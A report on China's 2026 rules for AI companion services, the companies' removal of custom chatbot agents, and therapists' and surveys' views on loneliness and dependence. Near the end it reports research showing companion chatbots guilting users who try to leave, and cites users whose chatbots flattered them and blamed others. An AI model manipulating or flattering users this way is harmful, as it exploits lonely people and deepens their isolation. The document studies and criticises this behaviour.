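# Therapists' views on China's 2026 AI companion restrictions and loneliness

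## What China restricted in July 2026 and what the companies removed

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for ongoing emotional contact, as a friend, partner or relative, rather than for tasks. China's first rules specifically for such services took effect on 15 July 2026. Around that date, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba removed a feature from their general chatbot apps that had let users create AI partners and friends, and in some cases copies of dead relatives. The companies removed more than the rules required. Therapists, users and officials have since argued about how the loss affects lonely people.

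In ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, all general-purpose assistants, a user could create a custom agent by giving the chatbot a name, a character and a voice. The apps called these simply "agents". As IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) described Doubao's version, the user set the agent's identity, tone and field of knowledge, and each agent kept a separate memory of its conversations. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, singled out long-term memory and role-setting as the abilities that make users feel they are talking to a real person. Many custom agents were not companions. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) mentions language practice and scenario writing among their uses, and distinguishes them from the autonomous AI agents that shop, book or automate office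 work, which the companies kept.

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer human contact than one wants, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Social isolation means having few contacts, whether or not this distresses the person, so a student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely without being isolated. Emotional dependence, the Chinese regulators' main worry, means relying on an AI companion so heavily that its absence causes distress or daily life suffers.

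### The text of the Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services ("the Measures") on 10 April 2026. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to AI services for the public in China that imitate a natural person's character, patterns of thought and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support, through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. A study assistant that gradually becomes a confidant could therefore lose its exemption, a difficulty that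 Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* raises. Article 2 gives no number of conversations or weeks that makes an interaction "sustained", and no test for whether it is "emotional".

Article 8 contains the central prohibition: providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. The clause runs these elements together, and English-speaking lawyers have interpreted the combination differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and", while Just Security treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. On Just Security's stricter reading, a companion that makes its user dependent breaks the rule even if the user's friendships are intact. Article 8 also forbids emotional manipulation that leads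 users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

The 32 articles of the Measures do not use the word "loneliness" or define dependence. Judging the Measures by their effect on loneliness is reasonable, but the drafters did not include that test.

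The rules are much stricter for minors. Article 14 bars providers from offering them virtual partners, virtual relatives or any other virtual intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for every other kind of humanlike service, and providers must build a minor mode with time limits, regular reminders of reality and a way for guardians to block particular characters. According to Just Security, minor mode on Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, leaves four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. However, the app's privacy policy of 15 July still described age verification as something it "may" require.

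Adults in China may still have AI boyfriends, and companies may still sell them if they meet the duties on design, warnings and safety. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into companionship for the elderly and support for groups with special needs. The drafters also softened the rules on companionship for the elderly. Singer and Sheehan (2026) write in *China Is Worried About AI Companions* that the December 2025 draft would have stopped AI systems from imitating the relatives of elderly users. Article 15 of the final version calls only for guidance on healthy use, visible risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help.

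The rules do affect adults, by interrupting their use. Article 18 requires providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describes this reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the article applies it to everyone. If a provider notices excessive dependence or a tendency to addiction, it must also display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. Neither measure ends the conversation, and whether such reminders change what people do is disputed.

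If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the service to produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user plainly shows an intention of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details Article 12 requires it to collect. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm, but the final text does not. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection to that requirement, which was that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse.

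The heaviest burden on companies is probably the safety assessment under Article 22. A provider must carry one out and file the report with the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service, adds functions to one, or uses new technology that substantially changes one. It must also do so when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or poses a risk to national security or the public interest. App stores must check the assessment before they list an app. Oddly, given the purpose of the rules, the assessment has no separate heading for dependence. Just Security points out that it covers dependence only indirectly, through data on time spent and the general review of safeguards.

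### The official reasons

*告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that the regulator, in published answers to journalists, said humanlike AI had great potential in culture, childcare and care of the elderly. The regulator also warned of harm to minors' physical and mental health, threats to information security and to citizens' lives and health, and a worsening of what it called ethical deviations. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the rules as aimed at curbing emotional dependency on companion bots. It cited a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. Because the survey covered minors, it cannot show how adults use companions.

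Singer and Sheehan report that participants in Chinese policy discussions often cite a lawsuit against Character.AI, a US companion company. The mother of a Florida teenager sued the company after her son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. Singer and Sheehan also see the Measures as continuing China's earlier rules against gaming and internet addiction, and as the first to apply this approach to AI.

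Some users suspect that the government also wants women to leave their AI boyfriends and have children. A 22-year-old designer in Chengdu voiced this suspicion to Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, but neither the Measures nor the reasons the regulator gave the press mention birth rates.

### The shutdown, from June to October

Tencent acted first. 李 (2026) reported in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* that it gave notice in mid-June and users soon complained on social media that well-loved characters had vanished from Yuanbao. The feature closed on 30 June.

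ByteDance told Doubao users on the evening of Friday 3 July that their agents would stop working on 15 July. Alibaba made its announcement the next day. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), it would end Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest on 15 July. Doubao users had twelve days' notice, while Qwen users with a companion had six. Article 20 of the Measures requires advance notice before a service closes but sets no minimum period, so both companies could comply with short notice. On the afternoon of 15 July, 程 writes, a Beijing News reporter could still open the agent pages in both apps, although Doubao no longer let users create agents. By evening Doubao's agent tab had disappeared.

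The companies also treated the conversations differently. ByteDance let Doubao users view theirs in a read-only archive until 15 October and save them as screenshots or exported text. Alibaba offered no archive. Before the closure, Qwen users with an up-to-date version of the app could export their chats and view their agents' settings (王, 2026, *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*). Afterwards they had no access, and the company said it would delete the data in accordance with the law.

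Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to let users copy and delete their conversation records, so The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* is wrong about chats when it claims that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. But users could not move a working character, with its accumulated memory, into another product. As 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains, a character's manner comes from its written persona, the underlying model, the system that selects old memories and the safety settings working together. A saved chat preserves what the character said but cannot produce new replies, and many users grieved as a result.

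No public account seems to exist of what ByteDance did with Doubao's archive after the 15 October deadline, which 爱范儿 reminded users of that day. The company's notice had said only that it would handle the data under its privacy policy, after which nobody could view or recover them in the app. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, relayed a report that the data would be permanently deleted, which goes further than the notice. The Measures were still in force in late November, when a commentator in 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026) argued that their protection of users' rights needed more detail, including separate controls for adjusting features that strengthen emotional attachment.

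### How many people lost a companion

Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published how many people kept a companion on Doubao or Qwen. The available figures mostly count everyone who uses the app, including people who use it only for other tasks, such as translation. By that measure, Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen around 166 million, according to Just Security. The Next Web, citing the analytics firm QuestMobile, gives 382 million and 167 million for May.

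The nearest available figure to a count of the people affected dates from 2024, when ByteDance said users had built more than eight million agents on Doubao. The app had 26 million monthly users then and has grown almost fifteenfold since, but ByteDance has not updated the agent count. The number of agents also doesn't show how many people had companions, because one user could build a dozen agents and some were surely tutors or writing aids. Fortune's headline on Fu's report put the number of grieving users in the millions, which may be true, but no published figure confirms it.

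The Next Web reports that the dedicated companion app Maoxiang had about 4.7 million monthly users in December 2025 and its rival Xingye had 4.6 million. Maoxiang had fallen to roughly 3.9 million by the following June. Both apps had far fewer users than Doubao, which served the general public. These figures don't measure how many other people found a companion in Doubao without looking for a companion app.

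### Why the companies withdrew a lawful product

ByteDance gave only one reason in its notice, an adjustment of product functions, according to the summary in 每日经济新闻's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026). The fuller explanations from lawyers, analysts and unnamed people in the industry are informed guesses about motive, though they agree fairly well with one another.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the removals mainly to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks when he spoke to 宋 and 温 (2026) for *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*. Someone who works on content safety for AI products told 李 that the rules called for new safety assessments and that the big companies took their agents down before completing them. A company that writes fifty characters can test them all, but Doubao's users had made millions of their own. Zhu Keli, the head of a Chinese economic research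 institute, told 程 that platforms could not review all of these in advance, which made closing the feature the safe course.

The fines are unlikely to have worried the companies much. Article 30 sets them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a refusal to correct violations or for serious cases, and at up to 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars) where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The same article lets the authorities demand a halt to new registrations and, in serious cases, order the service to stop, and Article 25 requires app stores to suspend or remove apps that break the rules. These measures are a far greater risk for a company whose companions are part of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. That risk also explains why ByteDance could close the feature in Doubao and, in the same notice, invite users to build new characters in Maoxiang. A compliance researcher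 whom 李 quotes called this a possible isolation of risk, because regulators could act against the companion app without affecting the main product.

Vague definitions made the companies more cautious. Xue doubted that anyone could say when an exchange becomes emotional interaction, and thought companies preferred a blanket suspension to risking a violation. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also list the definition of core concepts among the shortcomings of the Measures. Before the final text, Hong Yanqing, a scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, suggested that emotional interaction should meet any two of three criteria, as Singer and Sheehan relate: the system is actively recognising emotion, the result affects its output, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. An ordinary assistant with no persona would qualify if it noticed distress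 and softened its answer. The companies also had to decide without a settled standard. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that the deputy head of a state standards institute was still calling for supporting standards on the day the rules took effect. Removing the personas and keeping the plain assistant was the simplest way to look like an exempt service.

Low returns gave the companies little reason to fight for the feature. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Ma and Zhang that the companies were probably also cutting investment in a business of limited commercial viability. Doubao introduced paid functions in late June and built them around office work, 宋 and 温 note. Companionship is expensive to supply because every consoling reply uses computing power, and the users who talk longest cost the most. Character.AI was losing eight to nine million dollars a month when it filed for bankruptcy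 protection in October 2026, despite still having about 12 million monthly users, according to 爱范儿. The comparison with ByteDance is loose, because Character.AI also carried the costs of American lawsuits.

The timing leaves little doubt that the Measures prompted the shutdown, but how much of it to attribute to the law is partly a matter of judgement. A week before the deadline, Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute for the electronics industry, told 科技日报 that the rules put guardrails on custom agents without holding them back. Other companies acted as if he was right. One AI companion firm told 李 that it planned no major changes beyond tighter compliance. On 13 July, two days before the rules took effect, the games studio miHoYo released a new AI companion, a piano student from Shanghai who answers letters. The Next Web reports that more than 100,000 people downloaded it within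 a day.

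## How divided therapists are: the press reports, surveys and professional bodies

The impression that therapists disagree about the shutdown comes in large part from two articles on TechRadar, a technology news site. In July 2026 it reported that therapists thought the Chinese ban was "for the best". In August it published a therapist's doubts about banning AI companions. Both articles quote only one therapist, Amy Sutton of Freedom Counselling in the UK.

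### Where Sutton's remarks came from

Rowan Davies's July article for TechRadar, *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships*, described the new rules, the removal of the custom agents and the distress of a 19-year-old student who had lost an AI partner of more than a year. The plural "therapists" appears only in the headline. Sutton's quoted remarks do not mention China, the Measures or any ban. Davies introduced them with the words "Back in May" and wrote that the site had spoken at that time to a British user who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

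The same quotations appear in TechRadar's *I interviewed a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT* (2025), by Becca Caddy, and the May date looks like a mistake. Caddy's interview was part of the site's AI Week 2025. It describes Character.AI's decision to bar teenagers from talking to its chatbots as recent, and the company announced that decision in late October 2025. The Chinese regulator published its draft rules that December, so Sutton had almost certainly not seen any version of them when she spoke.

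Caddy had interviewed a woman called Mimi, who had struggled with her mental health for years and had used a written prompt to turn ChatGPT into a companion named Nova. Caddy then consulted Sutton about the psychology, ethics and risks of that relationship. The interview with Sutton does not include Caddy's questions, but Sutton's answers are all about Mimi's case or how AI products work. She does not discuss whether governments should restrict companions.

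Sutton's answers were mixed. She objected that companion apps "are designed for maximum engagement", to keep users subscribed, and that ChatGPT was never meant as a therapeutic intervention. Davies included both points in his July article, which featured no other therapist. He also included her remark that Mimi's story "feels like a failing of human services", which is at least as much a complaint about those services as about the chatbot. But he left out the favourable half of the TechRadar interview, in which Sutton said that people who say they love an AI companion should be believed, and that Nova had helped Mimi "expand her world beyond technology".

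Caddy consulted Sutton again for TechRadar's August article, *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*, and this time asked whether AI companions should be banned. Sutton said that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere". She also wanted more regulation, and repeated her 2025 complaint that most AI tools are built to bring users back and do nothing to help them move on.

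These two sets of remarks are compatible. Roughly, Sutton thinks the product tries too hard to keep its users and wants it redesigned, but not withdrawn. This is fairly close to the Measures, which forbid companies to induce dependence but leave adult companions legal. Sutton might well approve of the rules and regret how companies responded, but neither article records her view on that. Caddy asked about a ban, which China has not imposed on adults.

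A second therapist had already expressed the same combination of views to the site. Madina Demirbas, a relationships therapist, spoke to Caddy for TechRadar's *People are falling in love with ChatGPT, and that’s a major problem*, written after OpenAI replaced its chatbot's model in August 2025. She said a companion can be a stepping-stone back to human contact for some people, especially alongside therapy or a supportive community. She also thought that companies often aim to supply just enough artificial care to make users stay longer, so she is hard to assign to a camp.

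Some of the criticism in the press comes from people who are not therapists, and it shouldn't count towards either side of a professional dispute. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026), a journalist at the South China Morning Post, urged policymakers to look at how to support people seeking social comfort.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys are a better guide than quotations to what a profession thinks, if their questions are relevant. The most informative survey results are in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, which reports an online survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists conducted between 9 and 26 April 2026. Of these, 22 per cent had patients who used chatbots for friendship and 13 per cent had patients who used them for intimate relationships.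 These are percentages of psychologists, whether they had one such patient or ten, so they don't show how many patients have a companion.

The association then asked about effects. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68 per cent had heard or noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41 per cent said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. However, 36 per cent saw patients developing some level of dependency, and 15 per cent saw distorted thinking or delusions. These figures don't show how often each effect occurs among patients.

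It is also unclear whether the 68 per cent is good news. Mitch Prinstein, a senior science adviser to the association, told Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction", which he thinks chatbots fail to provide. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, said some chatbot features were "antithetical to what a clinician would do". For both men, the validation a patient feels from a chatbot may be the problem. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health who had no part in the survey, made much the same complaint as Sutton, that optimising a platform for engagement is different from optimising it for patient care. Evans said psychologists were not opposed to building on the technology, but that nothing on the market yet had the necessary expertise and safety.

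Answers to the survey's general questions suggest that many psychologists are themselves divided. The American Psychological Association reports that 54 per cent were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93 per cent had concerns about certain patients doing so. The two shares add up to 147 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 47 per cent must have agreed with both. The wording makes this easy because each question covers only some patients. A psychologist could be comfortable with a sociable patient chatting to an AI friend at night but worried about another who has stopped seeing anyone.

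According to Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026), 93 per cent of the psychologists in this survey were concerned that using AI for companionship could harm users' social engagement. This figure seems to bear directly on loneliness, but I would not rely on it much. The association's own release gives 93 per cent for the more general concern about certain patients and does not mention the companionship question. The two questions may simply have produced the same percentage, but Health Populi, a health policy blog, also presents the friendship and intimacy figures as shares of a subgroup of psychologists, which the release does not do.

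Another problem is the low completion rate. The association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists and reports a rate of 6.3 per cent. Psychologists with strong feelings about AI were presumably more likely to reply, but it is unclear whether that made the results too negative or too positive.

Counsellors sound more worried. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) describes a poll of more than 770 professional counsellors, conducted with NBC News New York. More than 53 per cent strongly agreed that AI agents can increase social withdrawal, and 77 per cent were concerned about exploitation in romantic relationships with chatbots. Nearly 71 per cent believed AI would worsen overall mental health.

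Of the questions in these surveys, the one on withdrawal comes closest to the Chinese regulator's worry about real relationships. But because its wording is "can lead", a counsellor who had seen one client retreat into a chatbot could strongly agree and still think most users come to no harm. The American Counseling Association does not report how it chose the counsellors, how many of those it approached replied, or what shares agreed less strongly or disagreed.

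Psychiatrists are divided over the use of AI in treatment, which is a different subject from AI companions. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 of its practising members in the US and Canada in January and early February. Forty per cent thought AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches, 38 per cent thought AI would make professionals more effective and 23 per cent were uncertain. AI-assisted treatment has a clinician in charge, which a custom agent in Doubao did not have.

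In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80 per cent of the psychiatrists surveyed were also very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. Clinicians know a good deal about dependence and loneliness, but many may have seen few AI companions in use, so their forecasts about these products deserve less weight than their reports of what patients have told them.

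British surveys mostly cover other matters. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) based its *Artificial intelligence and technology in therapy member survey report* on a questionnaire sent to 56,166 members in July 2024 about the technology that therapists themselves use. BACP's *The big issue* reports that 11.6 per cent of practitioners had used AI in their work, for tasks such as researching suggestions for clients or simulating counselling sessions. *AI in Therapy* (2025), from the smaller National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), is more relevant. It reports that members often raised concerns about clients using chatbots in place of therapy, though that is a different matter from using them in place of friends.

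Pew Research Center asked US adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). This is a more direct question than any of these professionals has answered. More respondents thought chatbots hurt such people than helped them, and younger adults were largely pessimistic too. Lay opinion can't stand in for clinical judgement, but the survey suggests that unease about companions is not limited to therapists.

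### What the professional bodies recommend

The fullest official position is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, published in November 2025. A fifteen-person advisory panel, mostly academics, contributed to it. It is expert advice, and the association's members did not vote on it.

One section of the advisory covers unhealthy relationships and dependence. In it, the association tells users to watch for signs of over-reliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding their use of it or spending excessive time with it. The association says developers should make clear throughout that the user is talking to an AI, prompt users to take breaks, reduce the features that make a chatbot seem human, and limit its memory so that users do not get the illusion of a continuous relationship. It wants policymakers to restrict features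 that foster high emotional dependence, including displays of empathy designed to increase engagement.

Much of this resembles the reminders and notices in the Measures. The American advice is arguably stricter about memory, since the Measures contain no general limit on what a companion may remember about an adult. A company that followed the advisory closely would make its product much less like a companion, even if it never shut the feature down.

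In the advisory, the American Psychological Association warns that constant availability and a personalised, humanlike manner can make a chatbot "an unhealthy substitute for human connection" for isolated people, and asks clinicians to look out for patients who use one this way. It also accepts that some young people and other vulnerable groups may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet. It expects dependence to be a greater risk in poor and rural communities, because a chatbot can become the main source of support where care is scarce. The association does not tell patients simply to stop using chatbots. Someone with social anxiety, for example, might practise introductions with one, as long as they go on to use the skill with people.

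Its recommendations don't address the withdrawal of a companion from someone already attached to it. They include no advice on notice periods, tapering off, or what a clinician should do for a patient whose companion has disappeared. They propose limiting memory without explaining how to do so in an existing relationship, where the user would notice the loss at once. The problem was already known. Three months earlier, as TechRadar reported, ChatGPT users had compared a change in the chatbot's personality to a breakup.

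BACP's public statements have a similar gap. Its *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* (November 2025) is about children who seek mental health advice from chatbots, and 19 per cent of the therapists in it reported children receiving harmful advice. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* came out in July 2026, the month the Chinese rules took effect. It does cover loneliness, but it draws on a YouGov survey of 5,058 members of the British public, so it cannot show what therapists think.

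The Chinese Psychological Society does not appear to have issued a public statement on the Measures or the shutdown. This is a serious gap because the people who lost companions are in China, while all the surveys of clinicians described here come from the US, Canada or Britain. A British counsellor's view of what else a lonely client could turn to may not apply in Chengdu.

None of the published survey results include a question about taking companions away from adults, so no survey supports a claim that most therapists welcome the shutdown or that most oppose it. The professional bodies' advice is about using companions. Sutton and Demirbas show that practising therapists can see value in companions while distrusting how companies build them, but two people cannot show how common that view is. The widespread concern about dependence doesn't show whether therapists support the shutdown,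 because a therapist who believes that a patient depends heavily on a companion has more reason to expect its sudden removal to hurt the patient.

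## The case for limits: companions that always agree can deepen isolation

Chen Kehan, a therapist who has practised for 20 years and has a clinic in Beijing, opposes emotional reliance on AI more bluntly than most of her colleagues. In March 2026 she wrote on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle app, that China should ban AI from psychological counselling. She argued that AI gives users whatever they ask for, "even if what you want is poison". According to Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI*, the many angry replies surprised her.

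Her proposal was about counselling, not AI companions, and she made it four months before the shutdown. But her reasons apply to companions too, because they concern what happens to people whose confidant never objects.

Chen thinks AI builds a psychological greenhouse, where users feel understood and mistake that feeling for change. In her own practice, she sometimes needs to confront clients. If a client is harming themselves in a hidden way, she deliberately makes them uncomfortable so that they face thoughts they would rather avoid. She says AI accommodates the destructive habit or even reinforces it.

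Chen also values the disappointments of a real relationship. One client arrived early and found her haggling with a curtain installer, which shattered his almost sacred image of her. They spent a long time that day discussing what the image had meant to him. She came to think their real relationship sustained him more than the idea of a flawless saviour. A custom agent can also disappoint its user, for instance when an update changes its manner, but it has no life of its own for the user to discover by accident.

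Chen's evidence comes from her own clients, and people who are satisfied with AI have little reason to see a therapist. She recalls a young woman who believed that six months of talking to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had improved her condition. In person the woman was deeply withdrawn, and she stopped coming after five or six sessions. Chen presumably had no way of knowing how withdrawn she had been six months earlier. Chen is also competing with AI. Another client left after an AI analysis of their session transcripts convinced her that Chen disliked her. Chen thinks AI is dangerous for psychologically vulnerable people but may be a useful support for those with a mature, grounded outlook.

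### Other clinicians who favour limits

*AI对心理健康意味着什么* (季, 2026) reports similar arguments from several psychologists at a September forum on AI and mental health. Jian Lili, the founder of the Chinese counselling company 简单心理, said that much of the work of therapy happens when clients direct anger or disappointment at the counsellor. They learn to tolerate an imperfect person and to repair the relationship together. A user who is annoyed with a chatbot can close the window or retrain it, so no repair takes place. Katie Aafjes-van Doorn, a psychologist at NYU Shanghai, feared that vulnerable people would use AI to keep avoiding real contact. But Jian welcomed AI's reach among delivery riders, migrant workers and housebound patients, whom traditional counselling rarely serves.

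Hospital clinicians have mostly warned about dependence among young people. Beijing Review's *Heart meets bot* (2026) reports that Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, has seen noticeably more adolescents who rely too heavily on AI conversations. One 15-year-old patient at the hospital kept mentioning a friend she couldn't live without, and only persistent questioning revealed that the friend was a chatbot. Li Songwei, a psychologist at the September forum, thought it dangerous to offer AI directly to fragile teenagers as a treatment. He argued that they benefit from conflict with parents who stay firm and rational.

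The psychiatrist Zheng Yi regards dependence on AI as psychological and on the same spectrum as gaming addiction, but not as a separate illness (赵, 2026, *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？*). Surveys often use "dependence" much more loosely. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* cites a Tencent Research Institute report in which more than 70 per cent of young Chinese internet users had experienced AI dependency, a share so large that it must include much harmless habit.

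The American psychiatrist Allen Frances, an emeritus professor at Duke University, writes about adults and about companions specifically. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship*, published in Psychiatric Times in March 2026, he and his co-author, Noorily, argue that the harm comes from companions that replace family, friends, partners or professionals. They point out that companies design companions to agree and affirm, which can reinforce delusions, suicidal feelings and eating disorders. But they think companions can help isolated people, and that society can't get rid of them. They call for openness about data, protection for children, regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and long-term research.

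None of these clinicians called for taking AI companions away from adults. They most strongly support limits for minors, and the Measures already forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

### How agreement could lead to isolation

Two prominent supporters of this argument are not clinicians. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, said that a companion that always caters to its user may leave that person less able to accept that other people won't. This, he said, would make people "more and more lonely". Wang Jiang, the head of the China Cyberspace Research Institute, argued in an article for the internet regulator that long exposure to companions can cause addiction and draw users away from their social circles. The Star reports that he also thought this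 exposure could dull empathy and "the ability to navigate disagreements".

Combined with the clinicians' remarks, their argument is roughly as follows. The companion agrees with nearly everything, so the user gets less practice at disagreement and begins to find people harder to deal with. Turning to the companion brings relief, which encourages the user to do it again. Time with the companion then replaces time with people, and the user becomes lonelier. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

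Users describe chatbots that often take their side. Xiao Yun, a Beijing woman with severe depression, told Sixth Tone that when she complained about arguments with her husband, Doubao blamed him for every one. 凤凰网's *“我想听什么，AI就说什么，那为什么不可以呢？”* (2026) describes a 28-year-old designer it calls Wanzi. ChatGPT coached her on how to win back a former partner and, when that failed, suggested that the partner might be autistic. She came to feel that the way it cast others as bad people made the real world seem frightening. If she is right, a chatbot's agreement can give users reasons to avoid people, as well as depriving them of social practice.

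Both women were using general assistants, though, and users can ask for something less flattering. Xu Lai, who finished her doctorate this year, told a counsellor she had built on Google's Gemini to keep flattery to a minimum and avoid easy comfort. It gave her several unwelcome labels, including impostor syndrome. Constant agreement is common in these products, but their makers could presumably reduce it.

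The claim that AI companions erode social skills is much more speculative. Chen Youhua, a sociologist at Nanjing University, calls AI chat an emotional sugar substitute and says that relying on it for a long time lowers people's tolerance for complicated relationships (工人日报's *AI陪伴：懂你也可能坑你*, 2026). This is plausible, but he cites no measurements. In Nanjing University's *NJU researcher shares opinions on emotional AI*, four Chinese academics in psychology and sociology said that conflict-free interaction may weaken young people's ability to handle real relationships, but could also serve as practice for conversation. Children seem more likely to fail to learn how to argue and make up than middle-aged adults are to forget how.

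Clinical theory most strongly supports the part of the argument about relief. Someone who dreads a party and stays home feels immediate relief, which makes them more likely to stay home next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. The person also never learns that the party would have been bearable. Exposure therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety, counters this avoidance by having patients face what they fear in manageable stages.

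A companion could make staying at home more pleasant as well as safer. A 21-year-old student known as A-Le described a similar appeal in *付费“复活”AI恋人* (封面新闻, 2026). He said that with an AI, you can start when you like and leave when you are tired, without having to deal with another person's lasting hurt and questions. He didn't think it mattered much whether this counted as escape.

But the established theory of how avoidance grows applies only if the user is avoiding something they fear. Li Huan, a marketing consultant in Beijing, told Beijing Review that he talks to an AI voice assistant for about an hour after work because he has no energy left for people. He may be avoiding them, or he may be tired and would otherwise have watched television. The theory can't be used to estimate how many companion users are avoiding people.

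The evidence that AI companions replace human contact is mostly anecdotal. A 60-year-old woman surnamed Zhai told 工人日报 that she feels something is missing on days when she doesn't talk to AI, and that she seems less inclined to talk to people than before. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her Doubao boyfriend since May 2025, according to The Star. That is more than 600 a day, which probably took time from something else, but the total doesn't show whether she gave up friends, sleep or scrolling. Wang Dengke, founder of the Chinese companion app 独响, told 封面新闻 that hours of use are a poor test for this reason, and that he would ask whether the relationship adds to a person's life or gradually replaces it.

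Even if a companion does replace people, its user could see fewer friends and still be content for as long as the companion is there, which would be social isolation without loneliness. Li Zhengxin's prediction of growing loneliness also depends on the companion eventually failing to satisfy the wish for human contact. Trials of companion use are a better guide to whether that happens than clinical theory, which doesn't settle the question.

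### Products designed to keep their users

Sutton objected that companies build most AI tools to bring users back, a point she repeated to TechRadar in August. They have a clear commercial reason to do so. Ai Qi, a media lecturer at Shandong Normal University, says in 光明日报's *AI陪伴“火”了，靠谱吗？* (2026) that people use companion products more often than task tools and convert to paid subscriptions more steadily. 北京青年报's *今天，你跟AI聊了什么悄悄话* (2026) points out that a company that judges its product by time spent and money paid has little to gain from helping a user end the conversation and go out.

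Payment can also become tied to the relationship, even if the company means only to charge for a costly feature. Jiaqi, a 24-year-old who spoke to 封面新闻, paid 35 yuan a month (about five US dollars) for more conversation and a stronger memory in her AI boyfriend. When she forgot to renew, he no longer seemed to know her and kept asking what he could do for her. His familiar manner returned soon after she paid.

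*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, is the most direct research on retention. The researchers examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six widely downloaded companion apps. In roughly 40 per cent of cases, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

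The multiple is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. The experiments measured engagement, not loneliness, and some of the tactics made participants more inclined to quit the app. Still, the study shows that a companion can keep people in a conversation they are not enjoying, which is hard to defend as giving users what they want.

According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), the Measures require a service to stop at once when a user asks to leave, and the provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Wang Dengke would go further, telling 封面新闻 that characters should not display loneliness, jealousy or fear of abandonment to make users pay. Subtler cases will be hard to police because, as 北京青年报 notes, a helpful design and an addictive one can look identical from outside.

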